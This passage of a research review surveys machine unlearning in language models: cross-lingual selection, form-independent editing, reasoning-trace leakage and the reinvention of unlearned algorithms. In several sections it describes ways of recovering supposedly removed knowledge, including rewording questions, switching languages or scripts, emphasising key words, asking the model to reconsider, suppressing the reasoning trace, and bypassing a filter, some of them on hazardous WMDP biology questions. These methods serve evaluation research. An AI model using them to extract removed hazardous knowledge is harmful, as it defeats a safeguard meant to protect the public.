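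Failure to answer in English was the best sign that the model had lost a fact. The score was 0.17 with English as the first language and 0.44 with Tamil when the researchers unlearned 3% of the facts. This could be because English is central to how the model stores facts. But the score doesn't account for whether the model could answer before unlearning, so some of the Tamil failures may just reflect the model's poor Tamil.

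Hwang and colleagues also made no comparison with a retain-only model to allow for lucky guesses. In a pilot study, a language model asked to invent people kept making them Canadian, so the researchers drew nationalities and other details from long lists instead. That makes lucky guesses rarer, but a score of 0.10 in Afrikaans and Spanish could still include some. At the smallest setting, that score is also based on only 38 facts.

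### When English itself is barely forgotten

*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, examined what happens when a developer unlearns in English only. The researchers invented 40 people and taught two models seven facts about each person in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. Both models learned the answers almost perfectly. The researchers then applied gradient ascent on the English questions, with and without training on the retain set.

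After unlearning in English, Llama 2 still gave 36% of the removed English answers word for word, compared with between 57% and 64% in the other four languages. This gap is weak evidence about whether forgetting spreads to other languages, because the method left more than a third of the answers intact even in English. The English answers also overlapped with the correct ones by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that figure exaggerates what the model retained. The answers were built from templates, so a wrong answer could share most of its words with the right one.

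By contrast, Qwen2 appeared to have lost the removed answers completely in English, German, Russian and Korean, because it had started to answer in Chinese whatever the language of the question. The scores compared its words with a correct answer in the language of the question, so they were zero on the forget set in those four languages, and zero or close to it on the retain set too. When asked in Chinese, it still gave 64% of the removed answers exactly.

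A test that compares wording would therefore have counted the facts as forgotten when the model might only have switched languages. Skow and colleagues' measure of residual access has a similar limitation, because it uses the probability of an answer in one particular language. In their later experiments, they also had the models write answers and used another model to count removed facts that appeared in any language.

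### Choosing a few languages to unlearn in

A developer can unlearn in several languages, but translating every request into every language a model knows would be expensive. Skow and colleagues ask which few languages would be most effective to unlearn in. They used nine models, each taught in six languages. They unlearned in every possible set of one, two or three of those languages and measured the residual access in the others.

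For models taught in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, unlearning in the worst set of three languages left about twice as much access to the knowledge as unlearning in the best set. Picking the three languages that work best individually isn't reliable, because their effects may overlap. English was the best single language for eight of the nine models, but in the same runs the best set of three left it out for three of them.

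Their method, COVER, makes the choice without trying out each set. It uses harmless questions from the retain set, translated into all the languages. For each pair of languages, it measures how similar the model's activations are for a question and its translation, then subtracts the similarity between the question and the closest question that is not its translation. A large margin, M, suggests that the model represents the same meaning similarly in both languages, so unlearning in one should affect the other.

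For a set of chosen languages, the coverage of a left-out language t is its margin with the best-matched chosen language s:

coverage(t) = the largest value of M(s → t) over the chosen languages s

A simple version picks the set of languages with the highest average coverage. COVER adds a scoring rule, fitted to the results of earlier unlearning runs, that also includes factors such as coverage of the worst-covered language. The developer only has to translate the facts to be removed into the chosen languages.

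On new sets of TOFU authors, COVER reduced the residual access in the left-out languages by a relative 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average over all sets of three languages. Even in the best cases, more than a quarter of the access remained, and in the worst about 45% did. The 7.8% is very uncertain because it comes from a test with Llama in which the gain averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.9 across different orders of the training data. In that test, reusing the best set from an earlier request gained 11.3 points.

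For the other two models, COVER chose the same languages as the simple version, so the fitted scoring rule made no difference. The rule did help on a different collection of documents. There, COVER picked the best of the 20 possible sets in both runs and reduced residual access by 21.3%, compared with 3.9% for the simple version. On real news articles with human translations, the reductions were only 2.6% and 6.1% when the test started from the beginning of an article, and even smaller when it started in the middle.

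Skow and colleagues argue against the obvious alternative, unlearning in every language in which the model learned the facts, because of the damage it does. They compared three options, averaging the results over the nine models. They chose the "best three" languages after seeing the results, so a developer might not do as well.

| Languages of unlearning | Answers that fully reveal the removed facts | Gibberish answers | Loss of probability on retained facts |
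|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. But the gibberish was measured on questions about the removed facts, which the model isn't supposed to answer usefully anyway. The loss on retained facts, which matters more to other users, was almost the same as with English alone, though higher than with the best three languages.

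The damage may also depend on how much the developer removes. These models were trained to unlearn 20 authors. When Xiang and colleagues removed just two authors from Qwen in all five of the languages they had taught it, its scores fell by 91 to 99 points on the removed facts, almost to zero, but by only about one point on the retained authors. For a small request, it may therefore be safer to unlearn in every language in which the model is likely to have learned the facts than to choose a few. COVER is more useful when there are too many languages to translate into, or so many facts to remove that training in every language would harm the model.

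## Does rewording the question, or putting it as code, bring the answer back?

In the Hindi experiment, changing only the script of a question brought back a removed answer. Changing the form of a question within one language can have a similar effect. A model that no longer answers "When was Stephen King born?" may still fill in the blank in a sentence about his birth, or pick 1947 from a list of years.

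Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured this using four forms of question about 200 famous people. Ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences require an answer in normal words. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the blanks, but the model replies with a label such as "A". The last form repeats the ordinary questions with an instruction to spell out the answer one character at a time.

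They applied GA and NPO to prose about each person, and DPO and rejection tuning to questions and answers. Rejection tuning teaches the model to give replies like "I don't know". The table shows how far, in percent, the probability of the correct answer fell on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first figure in each cell is for facts the model was meant to forget, and the second is for facts it should have kept.

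| Method | Ordinary question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.3 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |
| Rejection tuning | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
| DPO | 48.9 / 33.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 |

Rejection tuning had the largest effect of the four methods on ordinary questions and almost none on multiple-choice ones. It also cut the probability of answers the model should have kept by 48.1%. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions, whoever they were about, and the multiple-choice form didn't trigger the refusal. The 58.1% is therefore not a good measure of forgetting.

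GA and NPO were more selective, and their results better support the explanation Ye and colleagues propose. They think these methods make particular words less likely but leave the knowledge usable when the answer calls for other words. Training makes "1947" less likely after a mention of King but doesn't target the label "A", so the model can still use what it knows to choose the right option.

Multiple-choice questions alone can't establish this, because the correct answer is among the options and the model only has to recognise it. Guessing also limits how far the score can fall. If each question has four options, a model that had forgotten everything would still give the right label a probability of about 25%, a fall of 65% from Llama's starting point. The spelling test gives the model no extra information about the answer and isn't limited by guessing, yet GA's effect shrank from 42.5%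 to 14.6%, which points to residual knowledge.

The spelling result did not replicate on a second model, Mistral-7B. NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers the model was meant to forget by 79.5%, but it also cut the probability of those it should have kept by 71.6%, so it mostly damaged the model's ability to spell things out. On multiple-choice questions, GA and NPO had almost no effect on Mistral.

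### Turning Stephen King into Donald Trump

Ye and colleagues argue that a developer can't train against every form a question can take, and should instead change something all the forms share. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), borrows from knowledge editing and makes the model treat one person's name as if it were another's.

To redirect King to Trump, ROCR runs several sentences containing each name through the model and averages the activations at a single layer. If v is part of that layer's original output for King, and k and t are the average activations for King and Trump, ROCR changes one weight matrix so that the new output is

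v + (t − k)

A constraint based on 100,000 Wikipedia entries keeps the layer's output for other text nearly the same. The edit took 21 seconds and involved no training, while DPO took up to 40 minutes.

On Llama, ROCR cut the probability of the removed answers by 71.5% for ordinary questions, 59.6% for fill-in-the-blank questions, 24.5% for multiple choice and 28.7% for spelled-out answers. It beat the other four methods on every form, and the probability of answers the model should have kept fell by at most 7.8%. But the effect still depends heavily on the form of the question, which is the problem ROCR was meant to solve.

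ROCR also replaces true statements with false ones. When asked for King's first published novel, the edited model named *The Art of the Deal*. When asked where his family settled when he was 11, it began with "Stephen King (later known as Donald Trump)" and answered Queens, New York. Someone who asks to be forgotten may not want a model to attribute another person's life to them. And because King's name triggers the edit, it might have little effect on a question such as "Who wrote *The Shining*?", where the name is the answer and not part of the prompt.

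### When the new wording contains a clue

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning a fact should also cover what they call implicit knowledge. They tested more than a dozen methods on three datasets, using questions that reword the original, replace its subject, reverse the relation or require one step of inference. They found that unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained. A correct answer to an inference question, however, could be reconstructed from other facts the model still knows.

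A retain-only model can show how much the wording itself gives away. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, included one when they tested unlearning of 20 TOFU authors. They asked about each of 400 facts in five ways:

- the original question
- a paraphrase
- an indirect request to talk about the person
- a version with part of the question missing, or a request for the missing fact
- an explicit request to recover or guess the answer

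They checked whether the reply contained the exact answer, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the answer's wording it reproduced. The table gives averages over the five forms.

| Model | Exact answer | Wording reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.27% | 0.445 |
| Retain-only | 0.32% | 0.304 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 0.414 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 0.288 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 |

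The retain-only model, which was never trained on these authors, scored 0.304. That is higher than NPO's 0.268, which Yu and colleagues cite as a sign of partial recovery that the exact-answer test misses. TOFU answers are often full sentences that repeat words from the question, so a model can match much of the wording while getting the fact wrong. Of the methods in the table, only SimNPO clearly reproduced more than a model with no knowledge of the authors would.

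Some of the prompts even contain the answer. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei. The indirect version asks the model to talk about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who is that author, so the model can repeat the name from the prompt without recovering any unlearned knowledge.

Cascade, the paper's own method, suppresses the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the forget set, makes the model's representations of that material harder to tell apart, and lowers the probability of the answers. Its score of 0.043 is far below the retain-only model's, so it has over-suppressed the answers. It may also have left some of the knowledge in place. The paper also measures extraction strength, which reflects how readily a model completes an answer once it has the beginning. On Qwen3-4B, this fell from 0.833 before unlearning to 0.472 after Cascade,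 still well above the retain-only model's 0.089.

### Drawing attention to words already in the question

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, avoided adding clues by emphasising words that the question already contained. To find the important ones, they removed each word in turn and measured how much less likely the original model's answer became:

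contribution of a word = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question without the word)

The researchers applied six unlearning methods to three models. On questions about BBC news, the unlearned models relied on much the same words as before in 69.6% of the cases they got right, but only 35.4% of those they got wrong. They conclude that unlearning works largely by breaking the link between these words and the answer.

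Emphasising the words brought back an average of 51.2% of the lost answers about the news and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books. A model would rarely guess details from the news, such as the size of a pay rise for Scottish nurses, on the first attempt, but the researchers tried many combinations of words for each question, so it had many chances. Lucky guesses could account for much of the recovery on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which ranged from about 40% to 65% depending on the method. Finding the important words also required the original model, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Qian and colleagues later used the same technique in their tests of multi-hop questions.

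Other kinds of rewording can make a question harder. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested one unlearned version of Llama 3 8B on rewritten biology questions from WMDP. Accuracy was 34.5% on the plain questions, 44.4% when they were written as conversations, 33.8% as poems and 29.4% with variables in place of terms. Another alteration raised it to 59.2%. A developer who tested only the poems would have seen almost no effect from rewording.

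At least one method seems to suppress answers across several forms of question. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearning of TOFU facts with fill-in-the-blank and odd-one-out questions. Its own method brought the probability of the removed answers close to zero on the fill-in-the-blank questions and scored lowest of the methods compared on the odd-one-out questions.

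### Asking the model to think again

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when people ask a chatbot the same question twice, as they often do, again using WMDP's biology questions. In one version, they told the model that its first answer was wrong. This rules out an option, so a model that guessed both times would be right about half the time overall. In another version, they only asked the model to reconsider, which gives no information about the answer.

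The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with no earlier conversation before the questions. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.9% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| GA with retain training | 25.7% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| NPO with retain training | 25.4% | 52.8% | 30.0% |
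| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

The GA and NPO models must have kept a lot of biology in their weights, because a request to reconsider can't supply it. But their MMLU scores show that they could barely answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the second request may have restored some of that general ability. In that case, the first answers looked like forgetting only because unlearning had broken the models' ability to answer such questions. The gains were also smaller on a second model, Zephyr-7B, where the score for GA with retain training rose from 25.5% to 32.7%.

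RMU, by contrast, barely lowered the MMLU score, and biology accuracy stayed near chance after the model was asked to reconsider. Pan and Wang suggest that accuracy may have stayed low because the model rarely changes its answers, rather than because RMU removed the knowledge more deeply. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it only 17.6% of the time, compared with 90.3% for GA with retain training.

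In a second experiment, the researchers held a short conversation with the model before asking the test question, and corrected its mistakes. For Llama after GA and retain training, biology accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.0% when the conversation used multiple-choice questions about biology, and to 30.8% when it used similar questions about sociology. Since sociology worked almost as well as biology, the conversation probably helped the model answer questions in general and did little to remind it of particular facts.

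In the same experiment, the RMU model's MMLU accuracy fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation about the removed biology, but rose to about 61% after one about sociology. This is a serious drawback of RMU, because a user who brings up a removed subject could get useless answers to unrelated questions for the rest of the conversation.

### Code and structured data

A search of the research literature found no test in which someone asked an unlearned model for a removed fact through a programming task, a table or JSON (a common text format for data records), though one may exist. Some studies use code to get around a model's refusals, but they don't show whether code can recover unlearned knowledge, because refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge.

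The nearest experiment, *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), makes models unlearn an algorithm and then sets them programming problems that call for it. The models can run and revise their code, so they may succeed by working the algorithm out again.

Ye and colleagues' explanation gives no clear prediction for data records. A record for the invented author Hina Ameen would have to contain "Karachi", just as a sentence about her birthplace would. If GA had made that word less likely, the effect might carry over to the record. Rejection tuning might fail, as it did with multiple choice, because filling in a record doesn't look much like answering a question.

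A model may also be unable to fill in the record even without unlearning. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compared two models that were trained identically on a set of facts and, as far as the researchers could measure, learned them equally well. Only one had earlier practised answering five forms of request. When asked for capital cities in a list format that neither had practised, that model gave 97.7% of them correctly and the other gave none. The model without the practice also failed on short pairs of labels and values, which resemble entries in a data record. As with multi-hop questions, a fair test would include only questions the original model could answer in that format.

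## Do reasoning models reveal removed knowledge while they think?

The tests so far changed what the user asked, but a reasoning model can also bring back a removed fact through text it writes itself. Before answering, it writes a reasoning trace, often several paragraphs long, between two special markers. It then predicts its final answer from both the question and the trace. A model that has supposedly forgotten Stephen King might write in its trace that King is the author of *The Shining*, and then answer "I don't know."

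This can happen because many unlearning methods train only on the final answer. They make King's name less likely after the marker that closes the reasoning trace, but the training objective doesn't penalise the name before that point. Anyone running an openly released model can read the trace. Even if a developer hides it, a fact in the trace can lead the model back to the answer.

### Changing the answer but not the trace

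In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added a reasoning trace to each of TOFU's questions about invented authors. To make the traces realistic, they had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer similar questions about real authors, then had GPT-4o imitate those traces for the invented ones. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the traces and answers. This model was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output.

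They then trained the model to unlearn two authors, using objectives that covered different parts of its output. The table shows how much it forgot, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Training objective | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces |
|---|---|---|
| GA on answers only | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GA on traces only | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| "I don't know" as the answer, trace ignored | 0.92 | 0.08 |
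| "I don't know" as both trace and answer | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| A trace that reasons but reaches no conclusion, then a refusal | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" hid most of the answers but barely changed the reasoning traces. Because the authors are fictional, a trace that names the right literary award is strong evidence that the model still knows about them. The inconclusive traces gave the best balance, but their scores fell to 0.39 for answers and 0.18 for traces when there were 20 authors to unlearn.

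The trace scores are only a rough guide, because they partly measure how little the new trace resembles the original. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) showed that this penalises harmless openings such as "Okay, I need to figure out". It also found that, on 385 of 400 questions, the resemblance measures gave gibberish a better forgetting score than a coherent refusal.

### Turning the reasoning off

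Stopping a model from writing a reasoning trace does not reliably prevent it from revealing removed knowledge, and can make it reveal more. Yoon and colleagues started the reply with an empty trace, a technique called ZeroThink, or with a short statement that the question needs little thought. With most unlearning methods, the model's answers then kept overlapping with the removed ones further into unlearning, and sometimes overlapped more than with normal reasoning. After four rounds of training to refuse in both trace and answer, the model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but it still scored high when its reasoning was suppressed.

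The model had probably learned to begin its refusal inside the trace, so nothing prompted a refusal when the trace was already closed. The removed facts must still have been in the weights, because an empty trace can't supply them. Some of the overlap probably comes from shared wording, though, since the model scored 0.40 before it learned anything about the authors and 0.74 afterwards.

Suppressing the trace doesn't always have this effect. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tried ZeroThink on the same kind of model after unlearning with RMU. The model answered 30.8% of WMDP's questions correctly with ZeroThink and 30.7% when it reasoned normally.

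### What the traces gave away about biology

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in the traces themselves. They had OpenAI's o3-mini sort each one into one of four categories:

- it is irrelevant to the question
- it adds facts or inferences relevant to the question or answer
- it correctly rules out a wrong option
- it indicates or supports the correct option

A trace counted as a success only if it was irrelevant. After RMU, 19.7% of traces from the 8-billion-weight model and 31.2% of those from a 14-billion-weight model fell into the other categories.

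RMU had reduced the smaller model's figure from 72.5% to 19.7%, so it affected the traces substantially. Some of the remaining 19.7% may be luck, since a model that argues for an option at random will sometimes support the correct one. The percentage also doesn't measure how many of these traces came before a wrong answer, and a test of final answers would miss those leaks.

ZeroThink reduced the leakage only to 18.9%. Wang and colleagues explain that an empty trace does little to control a model on biology questions, which often don't need long reasoning. They also trained the model to avoid words such as "wait" and "but", which often signal that it is reconsidering. Leakage was still 19.6%, perhaps because the training used short pieces of text and such words tend to appear after longer reasoning.

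Their own method, R²MU, applies RMU to the traces as well. The developer gets these traces by splitting the forget text into pieces and having the model reason about each. A further term keeps the model's activations on mathematical reasoning close to the original. The full objective is

loss = RMU loss + α × average |M(r) − cu|² + β × average |M(m) − M₀(m)|²

Here r is a trace about the forget text and m is a trace about mathematics. M gives the activations of the model in training, M₀ gives those of the original model, and u is RMU's random vector. The constants α and β set the strength of the terms, and c sets the size of u.

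In the table, "reasoning" is average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and one of difficult science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| 8B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
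| 8B, R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| 14B, before unlearning | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

The smaller model lost all its measured reasoning ability without the mathematics term. With the term, its reasoning score fell by 0.1 points and the larger model's fell by 2.7. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by five to seven points, about as much as with ordinary RMU.

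The near-zero leakage may be the result of gibberish traces, which count as successes because they are irrelevant to the question. When Maccoby and Wang applied R²MU to R-TOFU, the model produced incoherent text on at least 95% of questions about the removed authors, and often never closed its trace. Their test covered invented authors instead of biology, so R²MU may behave better on the biology task for which Wang and colleagues tuned it.

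### Replacing the trace or interrupting it

In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) found another problem with these comparisons. The model that Yoon and colleagues taught about the authors and released scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the original DeepSeek model scored 62%. The R-TOFU results therefore come from a model that had already lost much of its reasoning ability, and Maccoby and Wang used the same model for their main tests. R²MU also collapsed on about 90% of questions with a second model, which Maccoby and Wang trained themselves. On a less damaged model trained by Li, Chen and Ding, however, R²MU scored only 0.46 for forgetting in traces. That measure gives gibberish a high score, so R²MU can hardly have collapsed on nearly every question there.

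CiPO trains the model to replace the removed fact with a false one. The model first writes a different answer and a plausible reasoning trace leading to it. Training then teaches it to prefer this output to its current responses to the question. Those responses are sampled again in each round, so that training also targets new leaks.

CiPO raised forgetting of two R-TOFU authors from 0.12 to 0.55 in answers and from 0.06 to 0.55 in traces. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. The researchers also chose 260 questions about real public figures that DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight model could already answer, and tried to make it forget the answers to half of them. Accuracy on that half fell from 80% to 32%, and a judge's rating of how much the traces leaked fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the other half rose from 79% to 81%. These figures show that a good deal of the knowledge remained,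 although the paper's abstract describes the result as "completely removing knowledge" from traces and answers.

The public-figure test showed that traces can leak facts from a model's original training as well as facts researchers have just taught it. Training only the model's final answer to be "I don't know" cut its accuracy on questions about removed facts to 5%, but its traces still had a leak rating of 0.64. The model also answered only 10% of the questions about facts it should have kept, so it had mostly learned to refuse.

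REDaCT does not change the model's weights. A small classifier reads each reasoning trace sentence by sentence, and the system cuts the trace just before the first sentence that reveals a removed fact. It then inserts a learned set of numbers that steers the model towards a refusal, and the model continues. No answers leaked in the main tests, and a judge model rated forgetting in the traces between 0.98 and 1. Performance on other questions stayed within 0.016 of the original 0.787. Replies to questions about the removed authors took 5.9% longer.

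Maccoby and Wang also wrote indirect questions, each drawing on about three removed facts. The answers still revealed nothing, and trace scores were between 0.92 and 0.99. But the classifier had been trained on facts about those same authors, so it already had examples of what to detect. REDaCT is a filter, so anyone who runs the model without it can access all the removed knowledge. *STaR* (2026) and *GUARD* (2026) also propose methods that act on the trace.

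### Does a leaking trace show what the weights contain?

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) questions a common way of measuring these leaks. The usual test compares how often a removed fact appears in the trace and in the answer. If it appears more often in the trace, one might take the difference as a measure of memory hidden in the weights.

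To check this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on facts about 60 invented authors, using traces that repeated each author's biography. They then applied NPO to the answers only. When they gave the model the first six words of a distinctive sentence about each author, the whole sentence appeared in 83% of traces and 60% of answers. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace contained it, the answer repeated the opening words and stopped.

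Next, they kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's own trace with a short neutral sentence. The share of answers with the full sentence fell from 60% to 37%, and with an empty trace it fell to 20%, which suggests that the answers did not depend only on the weights. When they repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed, the gap was 18 points, but the neutral sentence raised the share from 68% to 100%.

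On a Llama-based model, even the sign of the gap depended on how the scoring software classified replies. The model often left out the marker that closes the trace, so the software treated the whole reply as the answer, which gave a gap of −92 points. Treating the same replies as traces would have given a gap of +92.

The audit shows that the size of the gap is a poor measure of what the weights contain. But the researchers go too far when they suggest that a model may just be repeating a template it learned for its traces. The prompt supplied only six words, so the rest of the sentence had to come from the weights, whether or not the model could use it in an answer. The repeat experiment gives even stronger evidence, because the model completed every sentence after a neutral trace that contained none of the missing words.

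The finding that traces can expose removed facts therefore still holds, at least for methods that train only on answers. Li, Fan and Zhuang did not test R²MU or other methods that act on the trace. Their setup also made a leak likely, because they taught the model to recite biographies in its traces and never trained it to stop.

### Reciting a fact or working it out

When a removed fact appears in a trace, the model may be reciting residual knowledge, or it may be working the fact out from retained facts as it writes, as in the example of Camila and Wyatt. An R-TOFU example shows recitation, because the model writes that the Northern Star Award "comes to mind" and then settles on it as the answer.

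None of these studies of unlearned models separates remembered answers from inferred ones. Wang and colleagues put added facts and inferences in the same category, and the judge in R-TOFU rates whether a trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the removed answer. Reading the traces more closely might not distinguish them either, because a trace can present a remembered answer as a conclusion. For example, GPT-4o wrote R-TOFU's traces under instructions to reason as if it already knew the answer and to lead logically towards it.

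Research on models that have not undergone unlearning suggests that reasoning mostly helps them remember. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it, without reasoning, when given the passage that led up to it. When models built to reason couldn't recall a fact directly, reasoning recovered it 40–65% of the time if it was stored, but only 5–20% of the time if it wasn't. Some of the correct answers about facts that weren't stored may have been lucky guesses or deductions.

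Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think" repeated many times. The model then answered 26.2% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% with reasoning turned off. The filler contains no argument, so the extra computation must have helped the model recall the answers. The researchers also took related facts from the original traces, left out any statement that gave the answer, and supplied them to the model with reasoning off. This restored most of the benefit of reasoning.

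An unlearned model might recover King's name in the same way, by writing about his other novels first. But unlearning could also weaken those associations, and Shah and colleagues found almost no gain when ordinary unlearned models worked through two-hop questions step by step. Calderon and colleagues' test for stored facts would be hard to apply to unlearned models, because a model may fail to complete a passage after unlearning even if the fact is still in its weights. There is clearer evidence that a model derived the knowledge when it has to rebuild a removed method and show that it works, as in the experiments on unlearned algorithms.

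## Can a model work out again what it no longer recalls?

Someone who understands a problem may be able to reinvent a method for solving it, whereas nobody can work out Stephen King's birthday from general principles. Anyone can also check a reinvented method by running it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* therefore uses algorithms to test whether models can rebuild knowledge that they no longer recall.

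The researchers chose 20 well-known algorithms, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, and made three openly released models unlearn them one at a time. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, one that writes a reasoning trace (Thinking) and one that doesn't (Instruct). The third, Google's Gemma-4 with 12 billion weights, also reasons before answering.

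### Removing an algorithm and asking for a program

The unlearning had two stages. The researchers first trained each model on about 3,000 example replies that showed no knowledge of the algorithm. To make these realistic, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, collected the original model's puzzled reply, and then put the name back. In the second stage, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm and its uses. Another model judged the responses, and training rewarded those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm.

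The researchers then asked roughly 50 test questions on each algorithm. On average, 96% of Qwen Thinking's responses revealed nothing about the removed algorithm, compared with 94% for Qwen Instruct and 90% for Gemma. The models kept most of their general ability, although Gemma's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82% to 68%.

The next test used programming tasks that called for the removed algorithm. Each task had a time limit that ruled out slower methods. The model could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds per attempt. When a program failed, a verifier explained why without giving the solution. The verifier was the same unlearned model with different instructions, so it added no knowledge that the model lacked.

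The researchers ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description in words. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded before and after unlearning.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% → 30.1% | 77.8% → 38.8% | 79.3% → 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% → 6.6% | 39.6% → 13.3% | 44.8% → 46.6% |
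| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% → 35.2% | 83.3% → 40.5% | 84.3% → 73.2% |

For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any attempt without hints. Before unlearning, Gemma had solved each of those nine tasks in 21% to 95% of attempts. The models mostly recovered simple algorithms. A programming website rates 12 of the 20 as fairly easy, and 11 of those were each recovered by at least one model. No model recovered any of the six that the website rates as harder.

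With step-by-step hints, the unlearned models did almost as well as the originals, so they could still write programs and follow a method. General damage therefore can't explain most of the failures.

The researchers checked by hand every program that passed the automatic tests, and rejected some of them. One task was to find the value that fills more than half of a list. Gemma had unlearned the standard method, and instead wrote a program that picks up to 64 entries and counts how often each appears. The researchers didn't count this as a recovery, because someone could construct a list that defeats it. But the program would work on almost any ordinary list, so a developer who wanted to remove the ability, and not just one method, would consider the unlearning a failure.

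### Dijkstra and Strassen

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. It repeatedly takes the unvisited point nearest the start and checks whether going through it shortens the route to its neighbours. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two square matrices (tables of numbers). It cuts each matrix into quarters and combines them using sums and differences, so that it needs only seven smaller multiplications instead of the usual eight.

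| Algorithm and model | Before, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, Qwen Thinking | 100% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Dijkstra, Qwen Instruct | 2.3% | 8.6% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Dijkstra, Gemma | 52.3% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Strassen, Qwen Thinking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Strassen, Qwen Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strassen, Gemma | 60.9% | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |

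On Strassen's algorithm, only Gemma's result is informative, because neither Qwen model could solve the task without hints even before unlearning. Gemma's success rate fell from 60.9% to zero after unlearning. When given the seven products, it succeeded more often than the original model had, so it was missing the products themselves. These are hard to find by trial and error, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm rests on one fairly natural idea.

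The general hints differ in how much they reveal. The hint for Dijkstra's algorithm nearly states the whole method, while the one for Strassen's only suggests dividing the matrices and using fewer than eight multiplications.

Gemma did better on the Dijkstra task after unlearning than before. The original models may have used a familiar version of the algorithm that is too slow for this task's limit. That would also explain why a general hint raised the original Qwen Instruct's score from 2.3% to 89.8%.

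### Remembering or reinventing

Dijkstra's algorithm was also the one all three models had unlearned least thoroughly. Qwen Thinking and Gemma still revealed something about it in more than a quarter of their test responses, so their programs may have come partly from memory.

In one successful attempt, Qwen Thinking considered two slower algorithms that it had retained, then submitted a program that wrongly treated every link as equally long. In the fourth round, it worked out that it could meet the time limit "if we don't use a heap" (a way of storing items so that the smallest is quick to find), and wrote a program that scanned all the remaining points for the nearest one instead. Textbooks present Dijkstra's algorithm both with a heap and with this scan, so the model may have remembered the second version rather than discovered it.
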